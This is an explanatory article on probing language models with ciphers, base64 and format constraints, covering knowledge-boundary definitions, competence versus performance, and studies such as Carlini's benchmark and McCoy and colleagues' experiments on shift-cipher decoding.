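# Testing what language models know with ciphers, odd encodings and format constraints

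## How an encoded question tests a model

A language model is a program that continues text. When asked in plain English for the capital of France, it answers Paris. Researchers and hobbyists also encode such questions, using a fixed, reversible rule that changes how the text looks but not what it means. For instance, they move every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, or use base64, a format that computers use to send files as text. A related kind of test leaves the question readable and puts a format constraint on the answer, such as a forbidden letter or a required data structure.

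Models often do worse when a question is encoded, but the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The model may only have been able to continue a familiar English sentence about France, with no more general knowledge to draw on, or it may have known the fact and misread one letter. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because both count as a wrong answer.

### Tokens, prediction and written reasoning

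Language models usually read tokens rather than individual letters. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the model reads and writes each one as a single unit. The best-known symptom is that even the largest models used to find only two Rs in "strawberry". Most people blame tokens for that, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). The paper also points out that a leading space, a capital letter or a neighbouring symbol can give the same word different tokens, and the model has to learn that they all share one spelling.

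How much tokenization explains models' errors with letters is less settled than the strawberry story suggests. In *CharBench* (2025), a large set of tasks about the letters inside words, counting errors depended only weakly on how words were split into tokens, and more on the word's length and the true count. On questions about a letter's position, models did worse when the token containing the letter was longer. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that the numbers that first represent a token carry incomplete information about its letters, especially those after the first, yet models can still spell words out accurately. The paper describes spelling out as a separate learned task that shouldn't be expected to carry over automatically to reversing a word or inserting a letter. Ciphers require similarly unfamiliar operations on letters.

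A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Later training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

Models can learn some ciphers without being deliberately taught them. The web is full of base64 and tutorials about it, and the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* argues that learning the rule is a more efficient way to predict such pages than memorising every instance. (The post describes training as filling in masked words. The chat models it discusses predict the next token, but the argument applies equally well to them.) The post's evidence is a handful of examples, such as a chatbot correctly answering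 a base64 version of "What is the capital of Finland?", which make the explanation plausible but don't test it.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long task is easier when the model can write down partial results and read them back. Given an encoded question, it can write out the plain text, answer that, and then encode the answer letter by letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports marked gains in mathematics, coding and science from systems that use more computing power on such steps. A test that allows written reasoning can therefore produce very different results from one that forbids it, even for the same model.

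### Two encodings by hand

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, wrapping round from Z to A. ROT13 shifts each letter by 13 places, so A becomes N and N becomes A. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, and the same table encodes and decodes. Spaces, digits and punctuation stay as they are.

The ROT13 cipher moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, returning to A after Z. "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?", and its answer, "Paris", becomes "Cnevf". The word lengths, capitals and question mark stay the same, and every a becomes an n.

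Base64 destroys much more of the visible pattern because it works on bits. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines the method, which takes three characters (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits, and looks up each group in a table of 64 printable characters. The first three characters of the question, W, h and a, have the codes 87, 104 and 97, or 01010111, 01101000 and 01100001 in binary. Joining these and splitting them into groups of six gives 010101, 110110, 100001 and 100001, or 21, 54, 33 and 33, which correspond to V, 2, h and h in the table. The full question becomes `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/`. Paris becomes `UGFyaXM=`, where the equals sign pads an incomplete last group.

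A letter has no fixed counterpart in base64, because one base64 character can encode parts of two neighbouring letters. Adding a space before Paris changes its encoding from `UGFyaXM=` to `IFBhcmlz`, which differs at every position. *Base64Bench*, a test of how well models encode and decode base64, gives this overlap as one reason the task is hard for a model that works on tokens. Token boundaries also need not line up with the boundaries of base64's four-character groups.

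### Where an answer can fail

To answer the ROT13 question with a single word in ROT13, a model has to decode the question, recall the fact (or, for a harder question, reason its way to the answer), encode the answer, and keep it to one word. An error at any stage spoils the reply, but the tester presumably wanted to test only the recall or reasoning.

If a model gets each stage right 90% of the time, and errors at different stages are independent, only about two-thirds of its replies will be fully correct. It could still answer the same questions with 90% accuracy when they are asked plainly.

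The four stages describe the task, but a model need not go through them one by one. It might recognise the frame of a very common question and guess the rest without decoding every letter. It is also not always clear what counts as an error of form. The chatbots in *LLMs Understand Base64* sometimes only decoded the message, sometimes replied in base64, and sometimes refused to respond. When the prompt is an encoded string with no instruction, only decoding it is fairly reasonable.

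### The year after Washington's birth

In *My benchmark for large language models*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) released nearly 100 tests from his own use of such models. One of them combines all four stages in a single line. It gives the model a base64 string and tells it to think about the answer and "type just the answer in base64". The string decodes to "What is one year after when President george washington born?" (errors in the original). Washington was born in 1732, so the correct reply is 1733, or `MTczMw==` in base64. A short program decodes the reply and looks for those four digits. Carlini writes that the test is meant to see whether a model follows instructions to the letter, and adds that thinking in base64 is also interesting.

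One of the models whose replies Carlini published failed all five recorded runs, each time misreading the encoded question as one that had nothing to do with Washington. In one run it took the string to mean "How many letters are in the English alphabet?" It correctly answered 26 but encoded this as `MWY=`, which decodes to "1f", instead of `MjY=`. It also wrapped everything in an English explanation, so the checking program could not decode the reply. The model therefore failed at decoding, encoding and format in that reply, though it recalled the right answer to the question it had substituted. In another run it gave `Zm9v` as the base64 for the word "base64". That string decodes to "foo" and is one of the worked examples in Josefsson's standard, so the model seems to have remembered it rather than computed it.

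A second model got much closer. Its five replies to the same prompt decode to 1773, 1733A, 1733 followed by near-nonsense, 1773wa and 1773A. In base64, 1733 and 1773 differ by one character, a z in the first and a 3 in the second. Two of the five replies contain the right year, so an encoding error is a more likely explanation than a mistaken belief about when Washington was alive, though the replies alone cannot prove it. The program passed those two replies despite the extra text because it only searches for the digits 1733, but all five replies fail the instruction as written.

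Some wrong answers do not show which stage failed. Another model in the same records returned clean base64 containing only a year, which was 1994 once, 1789 once and 1962 three times. The encoding and format were correct, so the model could have misread the question or read it correctly and got the date wrong. (Washington became president in 1789, so that answer may be related to the question or may be chance.) To find out, a tester can add a comprehension check, a simpler control question such as a request only to decode the string. Asking the original question in plain English would then test recall.

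These models are old now, so their mistakes are useful examples of each kind of failure but are not evidence of what current models can do. Even in these records, one model returned exactly `MTczMw==` both times.

### What the probes are for

Carlini writes that he does not care whether a model memorised an answer or reasoned its way to it, as long as the answer is right. That difference matters a lot to most people who build encoded questions, and they want different things from the test.

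Some researchers use encoded questions to look for a model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer in at least one wording and what it cannot answer in any. A failed encoded question is weak evidence of a knowledge gap on its own, since the model may still answer the question in plain wording.

Other researchers want to distinguish a general skill from memorised patterns. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, chose shift ciphers because test items can leak into training data, which lets a model score well by remembering them. With a shift cipher, anyone can generate endless new items of the same difficulty, and remembering old ones gives no advantage. Someone who knows the rule for a shift of 3 should also manage a shift of 9. GPT-4o, allowed to write out its steps, decoded every English text at a shift of 3 but only about two thirds at a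 shift of 9. Musawi and Lu attribute this to shift-3 examples being more common on the web.

If familiarity with one shift raises a model's score, the test guards against contamination by particular items but not against familiarity with the rule. This sensitivity to familiarity is arguably what makes the test informative, provided the tester compares several shifts. Carlini found a similar contrast between base64, which models were very good at recognising, and uuencode, an older and now rare format for the same job. None of the models he tested could even identify a uuencoded file.

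Encoding is also used to keep test items out of training data, in which case the model is still tested on the question in plain text. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends publishing test files in encrypted form with the key alongside, for instance as a password-protected archive. Crawlers that collect training text will ordinarily not use the key. ROT13 and base64 are poor choices for this because neither has a key. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice in benchmark design, repeats a warning that some crawling systems automatically undo standard obfuscation. A model that reads base64 could also, in principle, learn a test item from the encoded text.

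### Brittle and robust capabilities, and the paired design

A capability is robust if it holds across equivalent forms of a task, and brittle if it appears in familiar forms but drops sharply in equivalent unfamiliar ones. The difficulty is deciding which forms are equivalent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as correct behaviour that survives changes that are small, preserve meaning or are otherwise admissible. It also notes that a paraphrase can look like a huge change if measured only by the number of edits. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical criterion, under which a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost.

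A ROT13 question meets that criterion, but it is a stranger case than the typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that Romanou and colleagues studied, because only a reader who can undo the cipher can get the information. The term "brittle" applies only loosely to a model that cannot read the cipher. It fits better when the model passes the comprehension check but still fails the question.

The basic method is a paired design, in which the model gets each question in both plain and altered form and the tester compares the results. Using the same questions matters because two different sets may differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets four of ten questions right in both forms, two wrong in both, and four right only in plain form. Its accuracy is 80% in plain form and 40% in altered form. The pairs also show which four questions account for the drop, and these are worth following up with a comprehension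 check.

Romanou and colleagues summarize such results in a single number, brittleness. They score every answer 0 or 1 and split the variance of the scores into variance from some items being harder than others and variance from the same item changing between right and wrong. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total. In the example, the average score is 0.6, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each of the four items that changed has a variance of 0.25 and the other six have none, which averages to 0.10 over the ten. Brittleness is therefore 0.10 / 0.24, or about 42%.

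Even mild changes to a question can affect a model's score. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change (typos, split words and the like) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for paraphrases. But Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their measure of sensitivity to wording includes random variation between runs, and they treat that part of the variance as an upper bound. The model that gave both 1733 and 1773 as answers did so with the prompt unchanged. One plain answer and one encoded answer can differ for the same reason, so repeated runs of both are needed to tell whether the encoding made a difference.

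## What it means for a model to know something

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France in English, but replies with nonsense to `Itmf ue ftq ombufmx ar Rdmzoq?`, the same question in ROT12, a rarely used cipher that shifts each letter 12 places. Most people would probably say the model knows the capital of France. It is harder to say why, or how many failures on other versions of the question should change that verdict.

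### One success is enough

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, proposed a formal definition that several later papers build on. They treat a piece of knowledge as something abstract that people can word in a nearly infinite number of ways. A model passes a question q if the probability that it gives the correct answer a, P(a | q), is above a threshold ε, which must be more than 0.5 and can be as high as 1. The correct answer must therefore be more likely than all other answers combined.

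A fact counts as prompt-agnostic knowledge if the model passes on every wording of the question, and as unanswerable if it fails on every wording. Everything in between is prompt-sensitive knowledge. Only the unanswerable facts lie outside the knowledge boundary. (As printed, the formula for prompt-agnostic knowledge also requires every accepted answer to pass. That can't work when a fact has two accepted answers, since "UK" and "United Kingdom" can't both have a probability above one half. Their experiments count any accepted answer, which is presumably what they mean.)

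If the threshold is 0.6 and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.01 in ROT12, the fact is prompt-sensitive but inside the boundary. Further failures can't move it outside. By the same definition, a failure in ROT13 alone can't place a fact outside the boundary.

The ROT12 failure means the fact is not prompt-agnostic, but that matters little. If encoded questions count as wordings, someone can always invent a cipher that the model can't read, so no knowledge is prompt-agnostic. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by testing paraphrases in ordinary English, though their formula doesn't limit wordings to these.

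A single correct answer proves that a fact is inside the model's knowledge boundary, but failures can't prove that it is outside, because no one can test every wording. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore separates two boundaries. The parametric boundary contains whatever the model could answer correctly in at least one possible wording. The outward boundary contains what it answers correctly in every wording the tester tried. Adding a ROT12 version of each question to a test can shrink the outward boundary drastically, even though the model hasn't changed.

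### Searching for the best wording

Yin and colleagues can't try every wording of a question, so they search for the one most likely to get the right answer. If that wording fails, the model probably can't give the answer under any wording, although the search may have missed a better one. The search also has to preserve the question's meaning. Otherwise it could put the answer in the prompt, as in "The capital of France, which is Paris, is".

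A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search works on these because numbers can change gradually and words can't. It goes as follows:

1. Start from a plain prompt, usually a sentence to complete, such as "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is", and convert its tokens to embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute a loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. L is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The answer may come anywhere in the output, so the model can write a few other words first.
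3. Compute a penalty R for changed meaning, which is the distance between the model's final internal representations of the altered prompt and of the original.
4. Compute a second penalty δ for embeddings that have drifted far from those of any real token.
5. Add these up as Φ = L + λ₁R + λ₂δ, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties, and adjust the embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers Φ.
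6. Wherever an embedding has come close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token. This is the projection step, and it turns the numbers back into text.

The search repeats this for up to 25 rounds. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't run it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

Yin and colleagues tested the search on PARAREL, a collection of facts with several hand-written paraphrases for each type of fact. LLaMA2, a small model from 2023, got 34% right with one plain prompt per fact, 55% when a correct answer to any paraphrase counted, and 71% with the search. The single prompt missed more than half of the facts that the search found. For GPT-2, an older model, the score rose from 9% to 48%.

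A search that can make a model produce any answer can't show what the model knows, so they also ran it on false facts, such as the claim that Adobe created IBM Connections. It wrongly counted only 3.4% of these as known to LLaMA2, about the same as trying the paraphrases alone. Autoprompt, an earlier search method that doesn't penalize changes in meaning, wrongly counted 88%.

The 71% is still probably too high. Three students compared optimised prompts with the originals and judged that 83% of those for LLaMA2 kept the meaning. In one published success, the search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", and the model correctly answered indigo. But the new prompt reveals that the answer is a dye, and indigo is a good guess for any natural dye. The test on false facts wouldn't detect this, because a hint towards the truth doesn't make a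 falsehood more likely. Another success is more convincing. The search only replaced the opening "The" with a start-of-text marker, and the model then named Australia as the country of the Australian Capital Territory.

These percentages are out of date. Paraphrases had a small effect on Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*, which suggests that the gap between one wording and many has narrowed a lot, although that test used multiple-choice questions.

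### A boundary drawn by confidence

*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses a second program to write new questions for the model instead of relying on a fixed list of facts. The program learns by reinforcement (trial and reward) which questions to ask next. After each reply, it computes the entropy of the model's word probabilities, −Σ P(w) log P(w), which is low when nearly all the probability is on one word and high when it is spread over many. The reward is the size of the change in entropy since the previous reply, on the theory that entropy changes most sharply near the boundary of the model's knowledge. The program also estimates the probability that each question lies inside that boundary, which is one half at a chosen entropy threshold and rises towards 1 as entropy falls.

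Wang and Lu used this on three small models, and tested entropy as a signal on three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They scored each measure by averaging the accuracy on answerable questions and the rate at which unanswerable ones were correctly marked as unknown. Entropy scored 67% to 70%, while the best of seven other confidence measures scored 62% or 63%. Using entropy to separate known from unknown will still misclassify many questions.

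Wang and Lu's boundary also separates questions, whereas Yin and colleagues' boundary separates facts. The English question about France could therefore lie inside Wang and Lu's boundary and its ROT12 version outside, without contradiction. It would be a bigger problem if the model decoded the cipher as a different question and answered that one confidently, because entropy would be low and the original question would be placed inside. Wang and Lu describe the inside as what a model can answer confidently and accurately, but entropy measures only confidence.

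### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures like these in infants and animals. They mainly use a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence and performance, which Firestone (2020) borrows in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

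The distinction is useful because researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them objects that appear to float, the babies stare longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so one project raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, this is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than a failure to speak would be.

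The model answers the ROT12 question correctly when it is asked in English, so it has the geographic competence. But Firestone also gives an example of knowledge that really is missing. English speakers who don't understand Mandarin lack knowledge of the language, rather than making a slip or having a lapse of memory, though they may know the capital of France. Likewise, a failure in ROT12 can be just a performance failure in geography but a real gap in the ability to read ciphers.

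Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under the same limits, or else adapting the task to each. His examples come from image recognition. When people have to choose from a program's own list of labels, they agree with its seemingly absurd answers, such as "crossword puzzle" for a meaningless pattern, more often than chance would predict. For a fair comparison on ciphers, people should at least have paper if the model may use written reasoning.

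"Performance" could become an excuse for every failure. To guard against this, Firestone proposes naming the obstacle and checking whether removing it helps. In one case, image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one version of the task, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers and an unsuitable task could not explain the gap, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference between people and those networks.

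### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what it means for a model to have a skill, such as adding numbers, rather than to know a fact. They think most practitioners hold what they call the orthodox view, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Like Yin and colleagues' definition, this view requires only *some* favourable conditions, but it also requires success across a range of instances.

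Harding and Sharadin object that reliable success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels. He has shown only that he can recognise vases he has already seen. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything.

They therefore add a condition, and say that a model has a capability if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds *when it tries*. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task, and assumes nothing about intentions. To test this, a tester can check whether the output changes when something that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is adding should no longer answer 57 if 23 becomes 24, but still should if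 "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". The test could also settle the case of the natural dye, by checking whether the model still answers indigo when *Isatis tinctoria* is replaced with madder, which gives a red dye.

Harding and Sharadin count only changes to a question that the model could meet where people actually use it. They mention translation as a change to leave out if a system will only ever receive one language. Without this limit, ROT12 would seem to be a problem for their account. Encoding a question doesn't change its content, so the answer should stay the same, and if it didn't, even the model's English answer would seem not to count as an attempt at the geography question. For an ordinary chatbot, it is reasonable to leave ROT12 out, and the model can answer questions about capitals. For a tool that solves puzzles full of ciphers, leaving it out is not reasonable, and the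 same model may lack the capability.

The nonsense reply may not count as a failure. If it stays the same when the encoded country changes from France to Finland, the model wasn't attempting the question, and their procedure discards such outputs before judging reliability. This could make a model that rarely tries look more reliable than it is, and they warn against claims that rest on a very narrow range of attempts. They also want each model in a comparison to get the prompt that suits it best. One model might need an explicit instruction to decode the text first, while another does so without being told.

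### Whether knowledge has to be robust

A definition of knowledge that requires only one correct answer is rather generous to the model. If a student can complete a sentence from the textbook but is lost when the teacher rephrases it, we would normally say that the student remembers the sentence but doesn't know the fact. A model that has only memorised a sentence can also succeed when the wording is familiar, so one success doesn't show that it knows the fact.

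Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that standard tests credit a model with a fact after one correct answer, even if it contradicts itself when the wording changes. For example, a model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. If the first answer is enough to show that the model knows the capital is Berlin, the second would seem to show that it believes the capital is Hamburg. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) argues that being able to reconstruct a meaning in many forms is a sign that a model represents the meaning. A model that answers correctly in only one form might be relying on the form alone.

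The search by Yin and colleagues uses the right answer as its target, so only someone who already has the answer can run it. A fact that only this search can bring out is useless to everyone else. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) therefore include stability in their definition of a model's knowledge boundary, which separates inputs that get stable, correct and suitably confident answers from those where the model tends to guess or overclaim. They test models on six levels of task, from recalling facts to designing secure systems, and place the boundary at the highest level where performance is still reliable.

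How robust a model's knowledge must be depends on the definition. The strictest of the five philosophical definitions that Fierro and colleagues adapt is Crispin Sartwell's, which treats knowledge as true belief and requires beliefs to cohere. To know a fact, a model must believe it, accept everything that follows from it and accept nothing that contradicts it. When they tested Llama-3-8B, it correctly replied that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but it also replied that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the strict definition. It does under a looser one, based on J. L. Austin's work, because its beliefs lead to correct predictions most of the time.

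The strict standard seems too demanding, since many people would give the same four answers. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about a hundred researchers and found no agreement on whether language models currently know things. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while computer scientists split 31% to 34%.

Requiring success in every form of a question fails for a similar reason. There is always some cipher that a given person can't read, so by that standard nobody would know anything. A definition that requires robustness therefore has to specify a range of forms. A sensible range would include paraphrases and simple consequences of the fact, because these take no special skill beyond understanding the subject. Reading ROT12 takes a separate skill that has nothing to do with France. So even a fairly demanding definition can allow that the model knows the capital of France,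 provided it can answer the question when it is rephrased in English.

The disagreement over paraphrases is partly about the word "know". If a model answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase of it wrong, *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a paper on factual errors, treats this as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but can't keep it stable. Yin and colleagues concede that sensitivity to wording also reflects how well a model has mastered a fact, but they left it out because they wanted a clear boundary.

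The argument for robustness is much stronger when the question is whether a model knows the cipher itself. If a model reads ROT13 fluently but fails at ROT12, it hasn't learned the general rule for shift ciphers. We can apply Harding and Sharadin's test directly by giving the model ROT12 text, stating the shift, and checking whether it still decodes as if the shift were 13. A model that can only read ROT13 would still be adequate for someone who only needs ROT13, just as Kevin could work for an auctioneer who only sells vases he has already seen.

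## Experiments on decoding ciphers and base64

In 2023, GPT-4 could read a fair amount of ROT13 and almost no ROT12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected a gap of this kind because language models learn mostly by predicting text. They thought this would leave traces even in tasks where prediction is no help. Decoding a cipher is such a task, since a fixed rule settles every letter. ("Autoregression" is the technical term for predicting each word from the ones before it, and the embers are the traces.)

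They predicted that a model would do better at a common task than at a rare one that is no harder, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They also predicted that it would sometimes do better when the input is probable, but expected this effect to be weaker.

Shift ciphers are convenient for testing this because the 25 possible shifts all follow the same rule, but people use a few of them far more than the rest. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the most common shifts are 13 (used on forums to hide spoilers), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1 (the obvious choice for a tutorial). A shift of 13 appears more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

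### Why a plausible wrong answer can win

The prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule. Someone decoding a message wants the output that is most probable given the input, and the rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext, and P(output) measures how likely that answer is as English, regardless of the ciphertext. For a reader who knows the cipher perfectly, only the right answer fits at all, so its likelihood as English makes no difference. Models rarely know a cipher perfectly, so several candidates usually fit to some degree, and those more likely as English have an advantage.

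GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in the test sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters alone favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" was 100 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would be 5 to 1 for the wrong word. If the model had decoded the letters better, so that they favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would have been 10 to 1 for the right word. A preference for plausible text therefore does little harm when a model decodes the cipher well, and it helps a model that decodes poorly if the message is ordinary.

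The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, and McCoy and colleagues expect any system that solves it statistically to show the same bias. They don't claim that a model computes these two factors separately.

The researchers expected the input's probability to matter less because a model can usually apply what it has learned to new inputs. It matters a lot when the answer can't be worked out, as with the birthdays of public figures, which a model can only know from having seen them. The effect was small on ciphers. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences into ROT13 and 11% of improbable ones, and the older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

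### GPT-4 and the apocalypse

For the main experiment, McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by having another language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make a very improbable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The prompt included the shift and an example, but no request for intermediate steps.

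At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It decoded 82% of the ordinary sentences at a shift of 1, 2% at a shift of 2 and 76% at a shift of 3, and less than 3% at every other shift. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 is hardly more difficult than a shift of 3. GPT-3.5 got 21% right at a shift of 13 and 0% at every other shift.

The frequency of a shift in C4 doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of forums and tutorials from C4, which is possible but hard to check from outside OpenAI.

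*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, added three more models. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 could decode almost nothing. Claude 3 did well even on some of the rare shifts, but it was still noticeably better at a shift of 13. So some models had learned a more general method than others from the same period.

One ROT12 message was `Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs`, which decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A reader who couldn't decode the message would have no way to tell from the reply that it was wrong.

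The sentence still has the same number of words as the correct answer, and its first four words have the right lengths. In another case, the correct answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason" and GPT-4 gave "Say what you, think and then be silent." The comma makes no sense there, but it comes after the third word, as in the original. Six of the first seven words also have the right length. GPT-4 seems to have built a sentence around the word lengths and punctuation, which a shift cipher leaves visible.

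Sometimes the output did not keep even the outline of the original sentence. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula accounts for this. If the model can get nothing from the letters, every candidate fits equally badly, so the answer depends only on how probable each text is, and famous quotations are very probable.

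To test the bias more directly, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar-looking but unlikely one. "Chanted" comes from this set. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the likely word more often than they gave the actual one, writing "own" for "owl" and "others" for "otters". ("Chanted" is a slightly unlucky example. ROT13 turns t into g, so a model that simply forgot to shift that letter would also write "changed". The other two don't have this problem.)

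One type of error doesn't fit the formula. At a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." General plausibility can't explain this, because "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The prompt was about ciphers, and its vocabulary seems to have influenced the answer.

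Tokenization might also explain all these failures, though ignorance of spelling is unlikely to be the problem, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. People might also find the shuffled sentences harder, but McCoy and colleagues didn't test any people. They suspect that people would be less affected than models, because a person can count through the alphabet the same way for any shift.

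### How small errors add up

Scoring whole sentences can make a small rate of letter errors look like a near-total failure to decode. If a model gets each letter right with probability p, and errors are independent, it decodes a sentence of n letters perfectly with probability pⁿ. With 60 letters, 99% accuracy per letter gives about 55% perfect sentences, and 95% accuracy gives about 5%.

If GPT-4's sentences had 60 letters each, its scores of 51% on ordinary sentences and 13% on shuffled ones would correspond to about 98.9% and 96.7% accuracy per letter, a difference of only about two letters in a hundred. Plausibility still has a real effect, but it would be much smaller than the fall from 51% to 13% suggests.

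Errors are not independent, because a model that misreads a word usually gets several of its letters wrong. Clustered errors leave more sentences error-free than the same number of independent errors would, so the true accuracy per letter was probably somewhat lower than these estimates.

McCoy and colleagues counted how many single-letter changes would turn GPT-4's output into the correct answer. The average was 3.4 at a shift of 13 and 68.4 at the rare shift of 10, which means GPT-4 was decoding the message with a few errors at 13 but mostly not decoding it at all at 10. The percentage of perfect sentences can't distinguish these cases, so it is worth reporting the number of letter changes as well.

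### Writing out the steps

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that GPT-4 couldn't decode rare shifts. The evidence here doesn't show that it couldn't, and most of their tests left out written reasoning.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested how much chain-of-thought helps GPT-4 decode shift ciphers. The inputs were single seven-letter strings instead of sentences, and ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Every string had two tokens, so differences in tokenization couldn't explain the results. GPT-4 scored zero on most shift sizes without written steps, and averaged 32% when prompted to decode one letter at a time.

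They also gave GPT-4 the same problem in numbers. With A as 0 through Z as 25, the ROT13 text "fgnl" becomes 5, 6, 13, 11. Subtracting 13 from each, and adding 26 if the result is negative, gives 18, 19, 0, 24, or "stay". GPT-4 solved these number sequences almost perfectly at every shift. So it could do the arithmetic, and at least in that respect its low score on letters was a performance failure in Firestone's sense.

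The obstacle is less clear. In another version, the prompt included the number for each letter and had GPT-4 convert the letters to numbers, subtract the shift, and convert back. This worked better than decoding the letters directly, but it was far from perfect, and GPT-4 still did best with a shift of 13. Unlike numbers, letters have to be converted, and they form words, which brings back the model's bias toward plausible text.

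Prabhakar and colleagues found three patterns in the scores:

- **Distance.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy if one moves forward by 1 instead of back by 25, so the effective distance for a shift of n is the smaller of n and 26 − n. GPT-4 sometimes confused the two directions, and went forward by n when it should have gone back.
- **Familiarity.** A shift of 13 has the greatest effective distance of all, and should therefore be the hardest. Instead, accuracy jumped there.
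- **Plausibility.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of the common words right and 26% of the nonsense strings.

GPT-4 got gradually worse as the counting got longer, which is evidence against pure memorisation because remembering examples would not explain a gradual decline. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was reasoning, but noisily, and with help from memory and from the probability of the answer.

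In their breakdown of the results at a shift of 13, the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps spelled the right answer in 16% of cases, for both common words and nonsense strings. Its final answers were right 70% of the time for common words and 26% for nonsense strings, so the whole difference arose when GPT-4 put the letters together and favored plausible words. If its steps gave S, T, A, Z, it might still answer "stay", which would fix the answer if the Z was an error but make it wrong if the answer really was "staz".

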